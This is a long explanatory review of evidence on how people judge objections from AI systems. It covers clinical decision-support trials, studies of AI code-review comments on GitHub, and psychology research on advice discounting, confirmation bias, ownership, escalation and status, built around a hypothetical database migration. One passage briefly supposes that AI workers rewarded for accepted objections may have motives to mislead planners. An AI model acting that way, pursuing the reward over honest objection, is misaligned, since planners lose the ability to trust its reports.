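The panel's ratings show that clinicians were right to ignore some alerts. Where the last check of the treatment was red, the panel found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits, compared with 33.6% where it was green. Red alerts about treatment were therefore informative, but the panel found no treatment error in nearly a third of the visits where the last check was red. Red alerts about tests were uninformative, since the panel found errors in ordering tests about equally often after red and green results. The left-in-red rate can't be used as a false rejection rate, because it counts ignored alerts whether or not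 they were valid.

In a later trial, an expert panel judged the alerts and the clinicians' responses separately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Penda's clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. This time nobody added incentives to use it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%).

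This is the closest available evidence to a planner judging an AI worker's objection, but the false rejection rate depends on what counts as a rejection. The totals imply that clinicians completely disregarded 16% to 25% of the appropriate alerts, and that the panel considered their response unjustified for 69% to 78%. These estimates differ because some clinicians took only part of the advice. Similarly, the planner in the database example might respond to the worker's objection by checking that a backup file exists without trying to restore anything from it, which neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes well.

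The unjustified responses also didn't clearly harm patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't, and Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference after adjustment. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so a two-week outcome is a weak test of whether the panel was right about the individual decisions.

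### Programmers' reasons for leaving AI comments unresolved

Programmers also receive objections from AI systems. On GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code, an author proposes a change and reviewers comment on it. AI tools now write many of these comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 AI comments on Python projects. People working on the projects marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's. These figures only roughly measure acceptance, because someone can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code.

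To find out why the others remained unresolved, the team read 470 discussions in which the code's author had replied to the AI tool, and sorted the replies by their main point.

| Author's reply | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left it marked unresolved | 114 |
| The code is that way on purpose | 112 |
| The suggestion is incorrect | 67 |
| Disagrees with the comment or questions its basis | 39 |
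| Needs further discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to someone else or back to the tool | 31 |
| Worth doing later | 25 |
| The drawback is an acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already deals with the problem | 12 |
| The comment has little value | 11 |
| Unclassified | 4 |

In 139 of the 470 discussions (30%), the author had accepted the comment or thought it worth acting on later. Counting every unresolved comment as a rejection would therefore overestimate how often authors reject AI criticism, and training a worker on that data would penalise it for comments the author had agreed with.

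The most common reason for turning a comment down was that the code was intentional. In 64 of those 112 cases, the author referred to a feature of the project that the tool had no access to, much as the planner refers to a second copy of the records. Experienced contributors gave this kind of answer more often, accounting for 60% of the discussions but 72% of the replies defending the design. Cynthia and colleagues plausibly suggest that these contributors understood their projects better, but they may also have been more attached to a design they had helped shape, and the replies would look the same in either case.

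Nobody checked whether the authors' reasons were true. Some would be easy to check, because a programmer can read the code to see whether it already deals with a problem. A claim that an odd piece of code was a good decision would be harder to check, since the author may be the only person who remembers why they wrote it. The discussions are also a small and unusual group. Authors replied to only 655 of the 15,652 unresolved comments and gave no reason for the other 96% or so. They may have read those comments and disagreed, or never read them.

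The nearest attempt at an independent check covers the comments but not the authors' explanations. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools and used a language model to assess whether each comment was valid and whether the author had addressed it. This can separate good comments that authors ignored from bad ones, and the paper reports that the model's assessments closely matched those of human annotators. But the model mainly assesses whether a comment is specific enough to act on. A comment can pass that test even if the project doesn't need the change, which is what the authors in those 112 discussions said had happened.

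## Which habits of reasoning lead authors to reject sound objections?

Psychologists have described four habits that could lead an honest planner to reject a valid objection. People give other people's opinions too little weight. They search harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with. They resist suggestions to remove part of an idea they consider their own. After a choice of theirs goes badly, they may put even more into it. The evidence for underweighting opinions is extensive and the evidence on unwelcome arguments is fairly strong, but there is little evidence on ownership and the results on failing choices are mixed. None of the experiments involved a planner answering a worker. A planner may also discount an objection for the good reason that they know more than the worker does.

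### Giving advice too little weight

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call the underweighting of other people's opinions *egocentric discounting*. Researchers usually measure it by asking someone to estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, then showing them another person's estimate and asking for a final answer. The *weight on advice* is the share of the gap that the person closes:

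$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

Suppose the planner in the database example thinks restoring the records from a backup would take 2 hours, and the worker thinks it would take 6. If the planner settles on 3 hours, the weight on advice is (3 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 0.25. Giving both opinions equal weight would give an estimate of 4 hours. This is usually better when two people are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, because some of their errors cancel out. If the restore really takes 4.5 hours, the planner's first guess is 2.5 hours too low and the worker's is 1.5 hours too high, but their average is half an hour too low.

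*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 participants. The average weight given to advice was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. A planner who gave the worker's estimate that weight would settle on about 3 hours and 34 minutes. The true average may be lower, because the pattern of results suggested that some studies with low weights had gone unpublished. When someone moves away from the advice, the formula gives a negative weight, but researchers usually record it as zero, which also raises the average.

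One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. The planner remembers why step 5 comes where it does, perhaps because the old tables cost money to store, but knows the worker's thinking only from a few sentences. In line with this, people take more advice when they know little about a question or find it difficult. But Bailey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Trouche and colleagues as a challenge to this explanation, so the cause of the discounting is less certain than the discounting itself.

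Yaniv and Kleinberger also suggest that people worry more about the bad advice an average adviser might give than they value the good advice. They would then treat an adviser with no particular reputation much like a poor one. The averages in the meta-analysis fit this fairly well. Participants gave 48% weight to advisers they had reason to think were good, 37% to those described in neutral terms and 32% to those described as poor. A worker whose record the planner doesn't know could therefore start at a disadvantage.

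People may discount advice even when they care about getting the right answer. Bailey and colleagues found no clear effect of accuracy rewards on discounting after accounting for other features of the experiments, such as what participants knew about the adviser.

These results apply only loosely to objections, because most of the advice was a bare number from an anonymous adviser on a computer, whereas a worker gives reasons. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, a well-explained objection should do better than 39%. *Decision-making for a social world*, an essay on the evolution of reasoning, similarly argues that people make better use of advice when it comes with arguments.

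A planner also has to accept or reject an objection, rather than move 39% of the way towards it. The average doesn't show how often people ignore advice altogether. If half the participants ignored it and the other half moved 78% of the way, the average would still be 39%. *Seeking advice* reports that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases, and *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analyses the strategies separately for this reason. The share of people who don't move at all would be a better guide to planners' verdicts than the average weight.

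### Searching for flaws in unwelcome arguments

*Confirmation bias* is the habit of gathering and using evidence in a way that favours what one already believes, usually without noticing. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read about two studies, one supporting each view, along with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and the two sides ended up further apart than they had started.

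Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, suggest that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind, and that the reader then searches their memory for reasons to reject the argument only if it conflicts with those beliefs. Someone could therefore find only true and relevant reasons and still reach a lopsided judgement, because they looked for faults only in arguments that conflicted with their beliefs.

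In Edwards and Smith's first experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan read 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. The students had given their opinions on these issues four to six weeks earlier. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion. In one, the premise was that the death penalty could kill innocent people, and the conclusion was that the state should abolish it. The students rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 7. Edwards and Smith told them to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they agreed with it.

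On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the argument against their side about half as strong as the argument for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing argument. The two sets of arguments were evenly matched, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.57 across all students.

The students then had three minutes per issue to write their thoughts about one of the two conclusions. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion wrote more arguments against it than those who agreed. On the other two, the death sentence for minors and roadside alcohol checks, neither the ratings nor the reading times differed reliably, so the bias doesn't appear every time someone reads an unwelcome argument.

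In the database example, a planner asked to run the restore test first might recall that a second copy exists, that the backup program has run every night and that the engineers are free only this week. These points all count against the objection. The planner is less likely to look for points that support it, such as that nobody has ever loaded one of those backups. After a minute's thought the objection seems weak, and the planner sincerely believes they have considered it carefully.

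Trouche and colleagues' experiments on logic problems were more encouraging, because people who examined an argument presented as a stranger's rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. The results probably differ because the questions do. A reader can work out the answer to a logic problem from the page, but can't settle that way whether a state should abolish the death penalty. An objection to a plan can raise both kinds of question. The planner can check whether a second copy exists, but has to judge whether the extra safety is worth a day's delay, and a one-sided search is likely to do more harm to the judgement than to the check.

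Planners who know their subject well may still reject sound objections. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports that people argued against political arguments they disagreed with and uncritically accepted those they agreed with. Their attitudes also became more extreme, especially if they began with strong opinions or knew a lot about politics. One plausible reason is that people who know more can think of more rebuttals. A planner who knows the database better than anyone else can quickly spot a bad objection, but can also produce a convincing answer to a good one.

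### Resisting suggestions that take something away

*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that something, such as an idea or a plan, is one's own, legally or not. In *Blind in one eye*, Baer and Brown (2012) tested how this feeling affects people's responses to additive suggestions, which expand an idea, and subtractive ones, which remove part of it.

In two experiments, people with a strong sense of ownership over an idea readily adopted suggestions to add to it and resisted suggestions to cut from it. The second experiment also examined why. Ownership and the type of suggestion together affected people's sense of personal loss, which affected how bad they felt, and these feelings helped to account statistically for which suggestions they adopted. In *Let it go!*, a Washington University in St. Louis article about the research, Baer says that when others take things away from an idea,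 "you get very upset." According to the article, people with little investment in an idea were more likely to accept cuts and reject additions.

The finding that owners treat the two kinds of suggestion differently is better supported than the explanation for it. Someone who thinks a suggestion is bad may both reject it and feel upset about it for that reason, so a correlation between the feeling and the rejection doesn't prove that one caused the other. Two experiments by one team are also limited evidence of how planners behave after weeks of work.

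If the result does carry over, a planner could judge the same concern differently depending on how the worker presents it. The worker could ask the planner to add a restore test before step 5, or to remove step 5 until a test has succeeded. Both would protect the data, but Baer and Brown's results suggest that a planner who feels strong ownership is more likely to accept the addition. The worker's actual objection was that step 6 should come before step 5, which is neither clearly an addition nor clearly a cut. One planner might see this change as an extra safeguard, while another might see it as the loss of an order they worked out carefully.

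A planner's false rejection rate would then depend partly on what the workers object to. Suppose workers raise 20 valid objections, and the planner rejects 2 of the 10 that would add something to the plan and 6 of the 10 that would remove something. The false rejection rate is 20% for additions, 60% for cuts and 40% overall. If next month's valid objections are 16 additions and 4 cuts, the expected overall rate falls to 28% even though the planner is no fairer than before.

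An outsider with no attachment to the plan may have the opposite bias, being too willing to remove steps and too reluctant to add them. If an outsider accepts more cuts than the planner does, some of the difference could therefore be the outsider's mistake.

### Investing more after bad news

In the studies of managers' appraisals, escalation of commitment took the form of generous ratings. Barry Staw, who introduced the idea, measured it in money. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), he asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with falling income. The company could put extra research and development money into either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students made this choice themselves, while others read that somebody else had made it. All of them then saw five more years of results, in which the product chosen first had done either well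 or badly. They then divided another $20 million between the consumer and industrial products. Students gave far more to a failing product when they had chosen it themselves.

If the effect is real, it is strong evidence of bias, because the figures are the same whoever made the first choice. But Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants and did not find the effect. Participants gave more money to successful products than to failing ones (p = 0.018). Having made the first choice had no detectable effect on how much they gave (p = 0.83) or on how they responded to bad results (p = 0.70).

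The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, so too small a sample probably doesn't explain the failure. Inattention may have contributed, because the survey didn't test whether people had understood it, although the team excluded anyone who took less than 200 seconds or more than 3,000. Staw had also asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this out because they thought it might affect the result for other reasons, such as by making the details easier to remember. Planners have usually had to explain a plan to get it approved, so if writing a justification is what commits people to a choice, Staw's version is closer to their situation.

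Other tests of escalation have given mixed results. Białek and colleagues cite one experiment that found it in simulated management decisions, another that didn't find it in marketing, and a third that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of an online catalogue of replications, lists the study by Białek and colleagues as a failure and a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports "partial support" for Staw's result. Preregistration commits researchers to a method and an analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

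Responsibility for the first choice is also only one of many suggested causes. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis to compare explanations proposed over more than 35 years. Some of the other causes, such as reluctance to waste money already spent, could affect people who had no part in the original decision, so replacing the planner halfway through wouldn't necessarily remove the problem.

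Suppose that copying the customer records takes twice as long as planned and the comparison in step 3 finds thousands of mismatches. A planner prone to escalation might assign more engineers to keep the original schedule, even though the mismatches are a reason to keep the old tables longer. When the worker then asks for a restore test, the planner has committed more engineers to the existing order of steps and sees the test as another delay. This could happen, but the replications are too inconsistent to show that it usually would. The appraisal studies are a better guide to planners, because grading an objection is more like rating an employee than dividing up a budget.

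### When discounting is reasonable

A planner usually knows more about the plan than the worker does. The planner may have read the contracts, spoken to the customers and seen an earlier migration fail. A planner who knows more ought to give the worker's opinion less weight than their own.

For numerical estimates, it is possible to work out how much less. Let $\sigma_P^2$ be the planner's average squared error and $\sigma_W^2$ the worker's. If their errors are unrelated and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combined estimate gives the worker a weight of

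$$w^{*}=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_W^2}$$

When the planner and the worker are equally accurate, the best weight for the worker's estimate is 0.5. If the worker's typical error is twice the planner's, the best weight drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The average weight of 0.39 from the meta-analysis is best if the adviser's typical error is only about 25% larger than the person's own. A planner who gives a worker's estimates that much weight may even be too trusting.

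This can't explain the average result in the experiments, because in many of them the adviser was another participant. Some participants were more accurate than their advisers, but on average the two were equally accurate, so participants as a group lost accuracy by favouring their own estimates. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, points out that the right weight for advice varies between experiments and is often unclear. Where the right weight can be worked out, as in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, people give advice less weight than they should. Even the 48% weight that people gave to good advisers may have been too low, since a non-expert should give an expert's estimate more than half the weight.

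An adviser's motives, as well as their accuracy, can be a reason for caution about their advice. *Decision-making for a social world* argues that evolution may have favoured some distrust of what others say because other people, unlike our own perception and memory, may want to mislead us. A planner could have similar grounds for caution if workers earn a reward whenever an objection is accepted.

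Superior knowledge explains only part of the confirmation bias results. It makes sense to spend longer on an argument against a well-supported belief, because that argument is more likely to contain a mistake. But Edwards and Smith chose issues on which supporters and opponents said they knew about the same amount. On most of those issues each side marked down the other's argument, and the two sides can't both have been better informed.

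An author may also have a good reason to resist some cuts, because they know what each step is for and a newcomer may not. That doesn't explain why cuts would feel like a personal loss, or why people with little ownership would turn down additions.

Students who had made the first choice had no more information about the products than the other students, so knowledge explains none of the difference that Staw reported. Knowledge also explains none of the difference in Bazerman and colleagues' promotion experiment.

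Outside the laboratory, people who know a plan well usually also feel that it is theirs. One way to separate the effects of knowledge and ownership is to give an outsider the planner's private information and ask for a second verdict on the same objection. If the outsider then rejects it too, the planner's knowledge was probably enough reason to reject the objection.

A planner who knows more than the objector may have good reason to doubt an objection, but not to refuse to check it. Suppose the planner is 90% sure that the second copy exists, and there is a 5% chance that the main backup is faulty. If the two risks are independent, the chance of having no usable copy after step 5 is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. If rebuilding the records would take 2,000 hours, going ahead without checking adds an expected 10 hours of work, while looking for the second copy might take ten minutes.

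## Do pride and status matter when the critic is an AI?

Pride and status affect how people treat criticism from other people. Managers who doubt their own competence are less open to employees' suggestions, and managers in general think less of employees who challenge existing practice. There is much less evidence about AI critics. Some programmers seem to take criticism less personally now that AI helps to write and review code, but programmers act on far fewer comments from AI reviewers than from human ones. Differences in comment quality could explain much of that gap.

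### Criticism from subordinates

A planner decides what a worker does and judges the work, so the nearest human comparison is a manager hearing a suggestion from an employee. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) studies managers with low *managerial self-efficacy*, meaning that they doubt they can be as competent as people expect a manager to be. It proposes that these managers discourage suggestions because suggestions threaten their egos.

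Fradera (2014), in *What I don't hear can't hurt me*, describes the two studies. The first surveyed 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company. Staff whose manager had low self-confidence were less likely to speak up, and said that the manager didn't encourage it. The survey can't show whether the low confidence or the silence came first, because a manager whose staff keep quiet has to solve more problems alone and may lose confidence.

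One experiment dealt with this problem by changing people's confidence directly. In it, 131 employed people imagined managing an airline with rising complaints. Some read that they were performing impressively, and others that people were questioning their competence. In the scenario, they were announcing a solution at a meeting when a maintenance chief interrupted with an alternative that he argued would be better for the airline in the long term. Participants whose competence was in question had less faith in the chief's expertise and were less willing to carry out his proposal or to ask him and his colleagues for help in future.

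The difference disappeared when participants first did a short writing exercise about their other good qualities. Fast and colleagues didn't ask people how threatened they felt, because few would admit to it, so this result is their main evidence that ego was the cause. The evidence is reasonable, although an exercise that put people in a better mood might have had the same effect.

Spencer's proposal was the same for everyone, so its quality can't explain why the two groups responded differently. But nobody established that the proposal was right. The confident participants may have been too easily persuaded, so the experiment doesn't give a false rejection rate. If the result applies to planners, a planner whose last migration failed would be harder to persuade about the restore test than one with a good record, even though the plan of the one who failed may need the criticism more.

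Managers also judge employees by the kind of suggestion they make. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared *challenging voice*, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, with *supportive voice*, which defends one. A worker's objection is challenging by definition. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies:

- In 281 restaurants, managers gave better performance ratings to employees who spoke up in support of existing practice, and more often rated those who challenged it as poor performers.
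- In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals read an employee's suggestions and responded as the manager. They considered the challenging employee less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less likely to accept the employee's ideas.
- In 51 student teams planning how to supply a bookshop chain's new music department, challenging suggestions also went with less support from the leader and lower performance ratings.

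The restaurant result may not reflect bias, because unhappy or struggling employees might complain more. The experiment with written suggestions is better evidence of bias, though a manager can reasonably hesitate over a challenging idea because it takes more work to adopt.

For planners, the lower performance ratings matter more than the rejected ideas. Burris's results suggest that a worker could get a poor grade for challenging the plan, even if the planner takes its advice. Employees often say they keep quiet for fear of repercussions. *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (University of Texas at Austin, 2009), an article about an early version of this research, concludes that this fear isn't just paranoia.

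The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study of *prohibitive voice*, which means raising a concern about a risk or objecting to how things are being done. The worker's request for an earlier restore test is an example. The researchers expected leaders to be more receptive when they felt close to the employee, but found that they weren't. A planner who has come to like working with a particular AI system may therefore be no more willing to hear that step 5 is dangerous.

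### Power and rivalry

Power also seems to make people listen less. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of professionals and their co-workers, and experiments that gave some participants a sense of power. People with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the last experiment, their final answers were also less accurate.

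*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found that people usually gave an expert's advice more weight than a novice's, but that people who felt powerful discounted both. Powerful people again gave more weight to the experts when the experimenters encouraged them to feel cooperative towards their advisers. A planner who feels in charge may similarly overlook a worker's record. If six in ten of one worker's past objections were valid and only one in ten of another's, the planner should take the first worker much more seriously, but may dismiss both.

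These results seem to conflict with those of Fast and colleagues, because people rejected suggestions out of too little confidence in one case and too much in the other. But these are different kinds of confidence, since a manager can be certain that a schedule is right and still worry that colleagues doubt their competence. The planner most likely to reject a sound objection may be one who has full authority over the plan, a firm opinion about step 5 and doubts about their own standing. Praising the plan to reassure such a planner could backfire. The writing exercise instead reminded people of their other qualities, without giving them any new reason to trust their solution.

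Rivalry can also make a good idea unwelcome. In *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) found that people were more reluctant to use an idea from a rival colleague than one from a competing company, because learning from the colleague threatened their own standing more.

### Two predictions about AI critics

These findings suggest opposite predictions about AI workers. One is that if rivalry makes criticism hard to accept, planners should find it easier to accept from an AI. An AI worker doesn't compete with the planner for promotion, and accepting its objection doesn't raise a colleague's reputation at the planner's expense.

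People expect a planner to understand the plan better than an AI that has been given only one step of it. If planners mainly fear looking incompetent, a correction from that AI could embarrass them more than one from an experienced colleague, especially when the whole team can read it. The same planner might accept an objection in a private message but argue with it in a shared channel.

The critic's identity could matter for reasons other than pride. A planner may reject an AI's objection because they believe AI systems are often wrong, and an outsider with no stake in the plan might reject it for the same reason. Any test of the two predictions has to separate this distrust from pride, and most of the available research does not.

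### Advice from algorithms

Research on advice from algorithms has two well-known results that seem contradictory at first. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

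Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In a standard estimation task that measures how much people rely on advice, participants gave the same advice more weight when the experimenters said it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The preference for algorithms was weaker in two situations that resemble a planner's. People favored the algorithm's estimate less when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. Professionals who forecast regularly also relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made their answers less accurate.

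A planner usually knows the subject, is defending their own plan and has seen workers make mistakes. All three make algorithm appreciation less likely. Even without pride, a planner may also come to distrust valid objections if most objections are invalid, as doctors can with drug alerts.

Neither set of experiments tested pride directly. Giving a number that differs from someone's estimate is a milder form of disagreement than objecting that they have planned something badly. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people also turned away from the model when the alternative was someone else's forecast, in which they had no pride at stake. The experiments are therefore better evidence about trust in machines than about the embarrassment of being corrected by one.

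### Whether programmers take AI criticism less personally

Recent evidence from software development gives some support to the prediction that AI criticism is less threatening. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. They asked 322 of those surveyed how code review had changed since programmers began writing code with AI. Of these, 31% agreed that authors now took their comments less personally, 12% disagreed, and 57% did neither.

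The interviewees suggested two reasons. Authors feel less ownership of code that an AI wrote for them, and when the reviewer also uses AI, the criticism doesn't seem to come from a person. One developer said that a reviewer could tell the author, "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me".

Only the second reason would apply to a planner who wrote the plan without help. The first would matter if an AI system had drafted the eight steps and the planner had merely approved them. The survey is only indirect evidence about AI critics, because it doesn't show how much each reason contributed and respondents were presumably thinking mostly of their own comments.

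The respondents were also reviewers guessing at how authors felt. An author may be just as annoyed as before but reply through an AI agent that is always polite. The survey does contain one sign of a change in behaviour. 31% of respondents said authors' changes failed to address their comments less often than before, and 24% said more often. Less defensive authors would produce this result, but so would AI tools that make revisions quicker.

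Taking criticism less personally may have a drawback. In the same survey, 49% of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said this had become less common. An author who doesn't mind being corrected because they never understood the code cannot judge whether the correction is right. A planner who is not attached to the plan could have the same problem, and accept invalid objections as readily as valid ones.

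### Human and AI comments on the same projects

The largest comparisons of human and AI critics also come from code review. Sun and colleagues, whose study of AI review tools on GitHub was discussed earlier, also collected 1,166 comments by human reviewers from the same 51 projects and the same periods as 4,486 of the AI comments. Code authors acted on 60% of the human comments and, depending on the tool, between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments.

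The paper's discussion describes these figures as shares of valid comments, but its detailed results show that they are shares of all comments, including praise and remarks too vague to act on. The gap is wider among valid comments alone. The last column below shows this comparison, calculated from the paper's counts and excluding comments whose outcome was unclear.

| Source of comments | Acted on, of all comments | Acted on, of valid comments |
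|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 60.0% | 79% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | 19.2% | 26% |
| ai-codereviewer | 6.5% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 4.2% | 7% |
| code-review-gpt | 0.9% | 1% |
| All four AI tools | 6.1% | 9% |

A comment counted as "valid" if it was specific enough to act on, whether or not it was correct. "Suggest to test thoroughly," for example, was too general to count. Authors ignored 91% of valid AI comments, but some of those comments may have been wrong, so this figure is not a false rejection rate.

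The differences between the tools suggest that comment quality matters a great deal. Authors knew that all four tools were automated, yet they acted on 26% of one tool's valid comments and 1% of another's. The most successful tool attached its comments to particular lines of code and gave its language model more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities. ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used tool, sent a short, generic request and often got vague comments.

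Authors also acted on AI comments more often when the comments offered a ready-made solution. They acted on 23% of comments that were more than half code and 4% of those that contained none. Every comment in this comparison came from old models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 families. Authors acted on 5.4% of the valid comments from the GPT-3.5 family and 12.6% of those from the GPT-4 family, so a current model might do considerably better.

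Many authors may never have considered the AI comments. After 87% of the comments from tools that reviewed a whole file at once, nobody changed the file again before the project accepted the code, compared with 8% of human comments. An author who thinks the work is finished has little reason to read another automated message. Similarly, clinicians at Penda Health sometimes received alerts too late to use them.

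On most projects, human reviewers can also withhold approval until the author responds, which these tools could not do. Some authors probably make changes they disagree with to get their code accepted, so the 79% for human reviewers may overstate how often authors were convinced. A worker that can object but can't stop step 5 is in the same weak position as the AI tools, and its objections may be easier to ignore for that reason alone.

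Authors with no more than 124 earlier contributions to a project acted on 16% of valid AI comments, compared with 3.3% among authors with more than 1,013. Pride or status could explain the difference, but so could better knowledge, as with the experienced contributors who defended their designs. Experienced authors may also work on projects where the tools' comments are less useful.

Authors with 320 to 1,013 earlier contributions acted on 81% of valid human comments, about the same as newcomers did, but on only 4.5% of valid AI comments. A general dislike of criticism therefore doesn't seem to explain why they acted on so few AI comments. The 81% figure is rough because there were only 32 human comments in this group. The higher rate for human comments could mean either that experienced authors respected human critics more or that those critics made better points.

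Sun and colleagues found 50 replies to AI comments that code authors hadn't acted on, and in 64% of them the author defended the existing code. That doesn't necessarily mean they were being defensive, since the author may be right. In one exchange the paper describes, an AI tool asked an experienced developer to test that a set of measurements still began and ended at the same times after the program had thinned it out. The developer answered that thinning naturally removes some points. When the tool explained its concern, he agreed with the aim but said rounding would make an exact test fail. The tool then proposed a test that allowed a small difference, and he adopted it. This is a hand-picked case, but the developer had good reason to reject the exact test and showed no lasting reluctance to learn from a machine.

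### Newer AI reviewers

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied newer tools that can plan a review and look up information about the project. They collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. Code authors adopted 56.5% of the changes that human reviewers proposed and 16.6% of those that AI tools proposed. This gap is still large, though smaller than the earlier one, and because the two studies measured different things, we can't attribute the narrowing to better models alone.

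To find out why authors had turned suggestions down, Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions to which someone had replied.

| Reason for not adopting the AI suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| It was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| Someone fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary, or the code already dealt with it | 16.4% |
| Someone said the problem was fixed, but made no matching change | 11.2% |
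| The developer preferred another approach or style | 10.2% |
| Someone planned to deal with it later | 8.5% |
| Unclear | 1.0% |

In about a third of these cases, people fixed the problem in another way or planned to return to it, so they had accepted the criticism and rejected only the proposed solution. The planner in the database example would do the same by rejecting the new order of steps but making a fresh copy of the old tables before deleting them.

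Pride could explain some of the other answers, particularly the 10.2% who preferred their own approach. It could also explain some of the 28.7% who called the suggestion incorrect, because the reasons came from the replies and no independent programmer tested them all. Zhong and colleagues did not analyze rejected human suggestions in the same way, so we can't tell whether authors gave AI and human critics different reasons.

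People and AI tools also phrase criticism differently, which affects the comparison. When people reviewed code written by other people, about 43% of their comments included a question, such as why the author had removed something. Only about 4% of AI comments on such code did. The AI tools nearly always stated a fault and proposed a correction, in language that was harder to read. A question lets the author explain and leaves them in the position of the expert. If planners are sensitive about status, they might accept an objection from a worker that asks "Has anyone restored a copy from this backup?" but reject it from one that announces an error. Tone, which a developer can change, could then partly explain why authors adopt AI suggestions less often.

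In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI comments led to a related change, with no further discussion, in 30.9% of conversations about AI-written code and 24.5% of those about human-written code. Pride among the human authors could explain this difference. But only 928 conversations were about AI-written code, and in 94% of them the same AI system had written and reviewed the code, so it may have been more likely to act on its own comments.

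### Separating pride from distrust of AI

A proper test would show the same valid objections to planners and to outsiders who had no stake in the plan, and tell half of each group that an AI had raised them and the other half that a colleague had. Let $R$ be the share of valid objections that a group rejects. The extra effect of being the author when the critic is an AI would be

$$\big(R_{\text{author}}^{\text{AI}}-R_{\text{outsider}}^{\text{AI}}\big)-\big(R_{\text{author}}^{\text{human}}-R_{\text{outsider}}^{\text{human}}\big)$$

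A positive result would mean that authors find AI criticism harder to accept than human criticism, over and above any distrust of AI that outsiders share. A negative result would mean that they find it easier. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Labelled as from an AI | Labelled as from a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Authors reject | 50% | 35% |
| Outsiders reject | 45% | 20% |
| Difference due to being the author | 5 points | 15 points |

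In this invented example, the formula gives −10 points because being the plan's author makes less difference when the critic is an AI. Planners reject AI objections more often than human ones, which looks like wounded pride, but outsiders distrust the AI label even more. Replacing the planner with an outsider would cut the false rejection rate for AI objections only from 50% to 45%. Hiding the label could cut it to 35%, if planners then treated the objections as a colleague's.

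The GitHub studies cover only the top row of this table, and the comments they compared differed in quality as well as source. Logg and colleagues varied the label while keeping the advice the same, but the advice was a number and didn't criticise anyone's work. To test whether an audience makes the correction more embarrassing, experimenters would also have to send some objections privately and post others where the planner's colleagues could read them. The GitHub studies can't test this because people other than the author could see every comment.

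## What does a worker learn when the author's verdict is its reward?

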